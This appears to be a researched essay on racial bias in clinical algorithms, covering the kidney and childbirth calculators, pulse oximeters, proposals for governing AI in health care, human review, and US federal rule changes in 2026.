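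The backdating seems to have helped. HealthDay (2026) describes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues with a sample of 181,314. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The study compared rates before and after the policy while transplants were increasing overall, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

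Many patients regained no waiting time. Nationally, hospitals adjusted 32 percent of Black candidates' listings in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 Black candidates gained waiting time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 had no old laboratory results on file to prove when they would have qualified, so removing race from the formula was not enough to help them unless someone found the records. The new equation has mattered less for some other decisions. A study of 300 Black patients, supplemented by 10,000 simulated ones, found that it made little difference to the dosing of diabetes drugs.

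The algorithm in Payton's caesarean example, which Hoban does not name, is presumably the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC). A woman who has had a caesarean can often attempt a vaginal birth the next time, and the calculator estimates her chance of success. The version that US obstetric researchers published in 2007 used her age, body mass index, previous births and the reason for the earlier caesarean. It also lowered the estimate if she was African American or Hispanic. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth and an earlier caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the estimate was about 75 percent if she was white and about 60 percent if she was Black. In 2021 the developers published a version that omits race and ethnicity and predicts about as well.

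The kidney formula at least had a biological conjecture behind it. The childbirth calculator reflected a pattern in past births, in which attempts at vaginal birth had succeeded less often among Black and Hispanic women, perhaps partly because of how hospitals treated them. If a doctor advised surgery because of a low estimate, the result would be another caesarean that fitted the pattern. This could produce the harm that Payton describes. The number of extra caesareans depends on how often doctors acted on the estimates, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

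### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from blood that isn't, so the device compares how much of each is absorbed and converts the result into an oxygen level. Manufacturers base the conversion on tests with volunteers whose blood oxygen they also measure directly. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs light too, as Neuroscience News' *Debiasing Artificial Intelligence* explains. The device reduces the skin's effect by using the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse, but this doesn't remove the effect completely.

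When pulse oximeters err in people with dark skin, they usually read too high. If a hospital gives oxygen to patients below 90 percent, someone whose true level is 87 but whose oximeter shows 91 will not receive it. Neuroscience News reports that standard oximeters are three times as likely to give a wrong reading for Black patients as for white patients, though this ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), notes that the differences between light and dark skin appear especially at low oxygen levels, when a mistake is most dangerous. Its advisers also thought that other factors, such as poor circulation, explained some of the gap.

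Pulse oximeter errors can also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly falters during the night. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers identified breathing events from airflow. Scoring based on oxygen readings picked up about 20 percent fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. A Black patient could therefore receive too mild a diagnosis.

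Payton is right about the direction of the error and the danger to COVID-19 patients, but she blames "the rapid speed of algorithmic development of pulse oximeters". That explanation is doubtful because the FDA cites a laboratory study of skin pigment and oximeter accuracy from 2005, some 15 years before the pandemic. MIT's *The downside of machine learning in health care* more plausibly attributes the error to manufacturers calibrating the devices mostly on people with light skin. This explanation fits Payton's general argument better than her own does, because the fault lies in whose data the developers used.

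The correction has been slow. The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance in January 2025. In the draft, according to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA asks manufacturers to test more people and to assess their skin colour both by eye, against a standard chart, and with an instrument. A new device that performs comparably across skin colours could carry a label to that effect. The guidance is not yet final, and it would not be binding even then. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit.

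### Whether algorithms should use race

In a 2024 paper with Hurd and Hood, Payton calls for minimising race-based medicine, which treats race as a biological fact. The case for removing race from formulas is strong where race stands in for something that doctors could measure. People who identify as Black vary widely in ancestry, skin colour and muscle, so a single multiplier will be wrong for many of them. A 2012 kidney formula that used two blood markers, creatinine and cystatin C, had a race adjustment of 8 percent, about half that of the formula with creatinine alone. This suggests that the adjustment had been compensating for the weakness of the creatinine test. In its draft guidance on oximeters, the FDA likewise asks manufacturers to measure skin colour itself.

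A race term can also make the effects of unequal treatment look like a fixed trait of the patient, as it may have done in the childbirth calculator. Several medical societies have acted on such concerns. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of lung disease, which doctors had underdiagnosed in Black patients. In 2023, an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should no longer consider race when interpreting lung tests.

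Obayemi and colleagues report that some people saw the change to the kidney formula as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. The strongest evidence for keeping race in some algorithms, however, concerns data quality rather than biology. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model of colorectal cancer risk that used patients' reported family history, which was less reliable for some racial groups than for others. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

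For example, suppose two men say that no relative has had colorectal cancer. One man's relatives were screened regularly, so his answer is good evidence. The other man's relatives rarely saw a doctor, so his answer is much weaker evidence. A model that omits race treats the two answers alike. If poor records are more common among Black patients, a model that includes race can learn to give their answers less weight. A direct measure of the quality of each family's records would work better, but a hospital may not have one.

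This argument depends on having a sound prediction target. A cancer diagnosis is a much better measure of illness than a hospital bill, though it would also be misleading if doctors missed more cancers in Black patients. If the target is cost, adjusting for race could make a model predict lower spending on Black patients and so recommend less care for them. Developers should decide what the model predicts before deciding whether to include race as an input.

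Removing race from a formula is also different from removing it from patient records. The cost algorithm never used race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could detect its bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-identified race. The transplant centers needed the same information to find the patients whose waiting time they had to restore.

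## The 2024 proposals for governing AI in health care

Payton's proposals for preventing such harm appear in *Targeting Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* (2024), a perspective article in the health policy journal Milbank Quarterly. The article argues for a policy rather than reporting an experiment. Its first author is Thelma Hurd of Meharry Medical College, and its third is Darryl Hood of Ohio State University.

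Hurd, Payton and Hood begin by noting that US health care costs nearly $4 trillion a year, yet the country ranks last among industrialized nations for maternal and avoidable deaths. They doubt that AI can fix this by itself, because the health system that would use it already excludes some patients. As a precedent, they cite value-based care, in which insurers pay for good results rather than for each service. They argue that it worsened the inequities it was supposed to reduce, partly because only 49 percent of physicians adopted it.

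The 2024 proposals call for the United States to adopt a national AI health strategy that achieves the "Quintuple Aim", minimises race-based medicine, and prioritises transparency, equity and algorithmic vigilance. They also call for patients and communities to have a voice in every aspect of developing and using AI.

### What the proposals would require

*Shaping the Future of Men's Health* lists the five things a health system should improve under the Quintuple Aim as patient experience, population health, costs, provider experience and health equity. These aims can conflict. An algorithm that finds the most expensive patients may help a hospital cut costs, but the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made care less equitable. A national strategy would therefore have to settle which aim comes first, or at least who decides. The country still seems to lack such a strategy. In June 2026,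 the health sector was asking the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to coordinate AI strategy across its agencies and to help with governance and evaluation, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

To minimise race-based medicine, a hospital would list the formulas that use race and check whether a direct measurement could replace race in each. "Minimise" is a sensible word because it allows for cases in which race corrects for poor records. Efird, Park and colleagues (2026) would keep more uses of race. After reviewing 166 articles in *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, they recommend race-conscious algorithms in countries where patterns of health differ by race.

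Responsibility for transparency would fall first on developers, who would have to disclose whose data they used and how well the tool works for different groups. According to Rutgers-Newark, Payton also wants the data reviewed more rigorously before they reach the algorithm, and developers who understand health care as well as programming.

Algorithmic vigilance means continuing to monitor an algorithm after a hospital starts using it, much as regulators watch for a drug's side effects after approving it. Every few months, a hospital could compare Black and white patients who had the same score to see whether one group turned out to be sicker. The hospital would need to record patients' race, employ someone who can do the analysis, and give that person the authority to have the tool changed or switched off.

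Including patients and communities goes further than the 2011 editorial's call to involve users in design. Patients would help decide which problems should be addressed with an algorithm, and would still have a say once it was in use. Payton's HIV website is a good argument for this continued involvement, because the students' reluctance to follow it became clear only after the launch.

Under the article's policy points, developers, end users, the public, providers, health care systems and policymakers should do all this "collaboratively". The points do not divide the work among these groups or set a penalty for neglecting it. If a company sells a biased tool, a hospital buys it and a doctor follows its advice, each can plausibly blame one of the others.

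### The 2023 guiding principles

A federal panel had made similar recommendations a year earlier. Two HHS agencies, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, convened the nine experts after Congress inquired about racial bias in clinical algorithms. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (2023), by Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, sets out the panel's five principles for those who build and use algorithms: they should promote equity, make the algorithms transparent and explainable, engage patients and communities, identify trade-offs in fairness, and accept accountability for the results.

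The panel applies these principles to five phases of an algorithm's life cycle, so its advice is easier to follow than the 2024 policy points. Suppose Denise's clinic wants a tool to predict missed appointments. In the first phase, the clinic and its patients would decide what the tool is for, such as filling doctors' time or helping people attend. In the second, the developers would check whether their data represent the clinic's patients and document any gaps. In the third, they would build the model and test it on different groups. In the fourth, the clinic would tell patients it was using the tool, explain how well it worked for people like them, and offer an alternative where appropriate. In the last phase, the clinic would monitor the results and update or withdraw the tool.

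The fourth principle, on trade-offs, addresses a problem that the 2024 policy points leave out. Common definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose a program has 60 places, and 40 of 100 Black patients need it, compared with 20 of 100 white patients. If the hospital accepts exactly the patients in need, it fails a test called demographic parity, which requires accepting equal proportions of each group. Accepting 30 from each group passes that test, but at least 10 Black patients who need the program miss out, and at least 10 white patients who don't need it get in. This fails another test, equalized odds, which requires each kind of error to be equally common in both groups. Chin and colleagues want developers to state such choices openly and to consider their effects on patients' health and on who receives care. By that standard, accepting exactly the patients in need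 is clearly better.

To strengthen accountability, the panel also recommended that organisations keep an inventory of their algorithms, that unfair algorithms be withdrawn, and that people harmed by an algorithm obtain redress. But it had no power to impose these measures, and it left the design of a legal framework to others.

### Whether a human in the loop catches bias

Chin and colleagues hold that an algorithm should not make decisions about patient care without human input. Payton's position is stricter. "You always need a human in the loop, particularly in health care," she said in Chapel Hill, as Hoban reports, and she told Rutgers-Newark that the human should be there "at all times". She reasons that treating patients takes discernment that selling books or clothes does not. Many scholars agree. Efird and colleagues found a general emphasis on human oversight in the articles they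 reviewed, but 64 percent of those articles were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces, so the agreement is poor evidence that oversight works.

Figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot program in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, suggest that human reviewers can make a large difference. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84 percent after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from the savings on denials, which makes an independent check more valuable.

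This supports Payton, though the figures don't show whether the reviewers were right or whether the AI's refusals fell more heavily on one racial group. A refusal is also relatively easy to catch because a patient who wants the treatment is likely to object, while nobody objects to a risk score that is slightly too low. When doctors could overrule the cost-based algorithm, they barely raised the Black share of the program above what it would have been if they had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores.

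A doctor is badly placed to notice that kind of bias because it is a difference between groups. If she sees Denise in the morning and Karen in the afternoon, each score may look reasonable, and she has no particular reason to compare them. She may be unable to detect a pulse oximeter's error at all, since she sees the same wrong number that the machine uses. An analyst with thousands of records can find the pattern, but perhaps too late to help Denise. Hospitals therefore need both algorithmic vigilance to find bias across groups and human review to catch mistakes about individuals.

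Constant review also takes physicians' time, so a regulator might prefer to relax it in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then checks only a sample of later prescriptions after the AI issues them. By Payton's standard, there is no human in the loop from the 101st patient on, because the physician can no longer stop a prescription before it reaches the patient.

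There is a reasonable case for such a scheme. If the AI could choose only from a short list of creams, its mistakes should rarely be serious. Patients would also not need a visit, and this is the sort of care Payton wants for people who live far from a clinic. The service could reach fewer of those people if a physician had to approve every prescription indefinitely.

The first stage could end before physicians notice a bias. Efird and colleagues warn that an AI trained mostly on images of lighter skin could struggle to recognise lesions on darker skin. If 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the AI prescribes badly for one in ten such patients, the chance that it makes no mistake with any of the 10 is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent. Physicians could then stop reviewing the AI's prescriptions without ever seeing the problem. A regulator could reduce this risk by relaxing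 review only after physicians had checked prescriptions for a minimum number of patients in each group.

### What hospitals and researchers have done

Few hospitals seem to have made equity central to how they governed AI before these proposals appeared. Researchers interviewed 17 people at 13 US institutions between October 2022 and January 2023 for *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024). They asked about inequity last, to find out who would raise the subject unprompted. Participants from nine institutions expressed some concern about equity or bias, but only four institutions had made it a priority in governance, usually because of one person's interest rather than a policy.

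Most participants thought of bias as a property of the model, to be found by comparing its accuracy across groups. One described a problem that this comparison would have missed. The institution had considered using a model to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that the clinic could double-book those slots. The model identified patients who needed a wheelchair or had no transport. Even if its predictions were perfectly accurate, a patient like Denise could make it to the clinic and find that someone else had her appointment.

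Money was another obstacle. One center had about half of a statistician's time for evaluating its models, and participants believed that small community hospitals accepted whatever their vendor supplied. Thirteen academic centers are a small sample, and probably a favourable one, since such centers tend to have more data scientists than other hospitals. The interviews ended before the panel or the Milbank Quarterly published its recommendations, so they are not evidence of whether either had any effect.

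In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies that had tried to reduce bias, for instance by rebalancing the training data, changing the prediction target or adjusting the model's output for each group. About 86 percent reported success, but the studies had no common standard for it, and none had asked patients or other stakeholders how large a reduction in bias would matter. The 86 percent figure is also uncertain, because the review counts the Obermeyer study as observing no effect, although changing the prediction target in that study removed most of the bias.

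None of the 35 studies had tested its method in real clinical use. The review describes the stages that Duke University's health system puts an algorithm through after it is built. The algorithm first runs on current patients without alerting their doctors. A small group of staff then try it and compare it with existing practice. The hospital deploys it widely only after that, and watches for declining performance. Methods that work on old records may fail at any of these stages. The review covers studies published up to November 2022, so it does not show whether researchers have done better since, or whether the same methods work on the language models that hospitals have begun to use.

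Only 13 percent of the articles on AI and health equity that Efird and colleagues reviewed defined health equity. A hospital that wants to follow their advice may first have to decide what it is trying to equalise.

### Federal rules in late 2026

In 2024, Hurd, Payton and Hood wrote that AI governance had made significant progress in the United States. That progress included a transparency rule from HHS's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. As Healthcare Dive reported when ONC completed the rule in 2023, it required developers of certified predictive tools to tell users how to use each tool, what its known risks were and how the developers would maintain it. From January 2025, developers had to supply 31 such items in what people called a model card, including who had funded the tool and what data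 it had learned from.

ONC has repealed this requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The new rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

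ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues more broadly that certification requirements take up developers' time and keep competitors out of the market. This burden is heaviest for small companies, because documenting a tool takes about as much work for ten hospitals as for a thousand. Delaying a tool can also harm patients. Payton told her Chapel Hill audience that AI could halve the cost of some treatments by finding disease earlier. The patients she wants to protect may be among those harmed most by a delay, since a tool like the knee-pain network could make more Black patients eligible for surgery.

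This is a strong argument against rules that achieve little, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the cards. It is less convincing against this rule. Many commenters opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so it hardly matters that doctors ignored them. The repeal also doesn't remove all of the work. A developer used to describe each tool once for everybody, but now every hospital that wants the information must ask for it in its own contract. Small hospitals that accept whatever the vendor supplies are the least likely to ask. HHS expects to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that estimate covers the whole rule, which drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, many of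 them about older technology.

The FDA does not review many of the tools inside electronic records. For those, the main federal protection is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation under it requires health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that they discriminate. A search for tools that use race would find the old kidney formula but miss the cost-based algorithm, which did not use race.

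The general ban on discrimination might still cover an algorithm of that kind, but HHS has weakened a related protection. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Under the rule, HHS will no longer rely on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. The cost-based algorithm is almost a textbook case of disparate impact. Section 1557 has its own regulation but takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far the change will limit claims about algorithms.

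The federal government has also turned against diversity programs, which affects Payton's call for more Black and Hispanic doctors. Hoban reports that by early 2025 the Trump administration was moving to eliminate such programs wherever they received federal money. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that admissions at Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557. A medical school that responded to Payton's call by considering applicants' race would now risk a penalty under Section 1557, which is also supposed to protect Black patients from biased algorithms.
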